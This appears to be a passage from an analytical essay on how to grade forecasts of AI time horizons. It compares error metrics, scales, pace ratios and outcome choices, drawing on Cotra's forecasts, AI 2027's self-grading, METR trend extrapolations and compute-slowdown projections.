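The choice of scale can change which of Cotra's forecasts was more accurate. If the true horizon were 54 hours, twice METR's figure, her January forecast would be 30 hours too low and her March guess 46 hours too high, so the January forecast would be closer. On a log scale the March guess would be closer, because 54 is 2.3 times 24 but 100 is only 1.9 times 54. Choosing between RMSE and MAE wouldn't affect this comparison, since each forecast has only one error and the two measures are then equal.

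By contrast, Cotra's January forecast would have differed very little between the mean and the median. If her uncertainty was roughly lognormal, its log standard deviation was about 0.6 and its mean was about 28 hours, compared with her median of 24 hours.

### Other ways of grading forecasts

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their scenario of rapid AI progress by calculating how fast each quantity had moved relative to the prediction, with 1 meaning exactly on pace. They did not use RMSE or MAE. Their ratio puts revenue, computing power and time horizons on the same scale, but when the ratios are averaged, predictions that were too fast can offset predictions that were too slow.

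Their overall result depended on how they grouped the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory they had originally graphed, which contained an error. An error measure means little unless the forecaster fixes the exact forecast in advance.

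The choice of outcome can matter even more. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's 80% horizon with figures from inside two AI companies. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of growth. Much of this gap may reflect the difference between tidy test tasks and messy real work. If so, a forecast could be accurate for METR's tasks and still badly mislead someone planning for AI in a workplace.

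Some forecasts will take years to check. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives from a simple model of AI progress that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If OpenAI's spending on computing slows as the company projected, the model predicts a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At METR's latest estimated growth rate, the horizon of public models would rise from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in under ten months. The 2029 and 2033 dates both start from the same METR trend, so if that trend understated the pace, both will probably be too late.

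The table of four forecasts has the same weakness. Three of its rows share one outcome, METR's 27 hours, so an error in that measurement would affect all three. Even if the four log errors were independent and normally distributed, the MAE would have a relative standard error of 38%, and with only two independent outcomes it would be 53%. The four forecasts also aren't a random sample, since people are more likely to revisit a prediction after a surprise.
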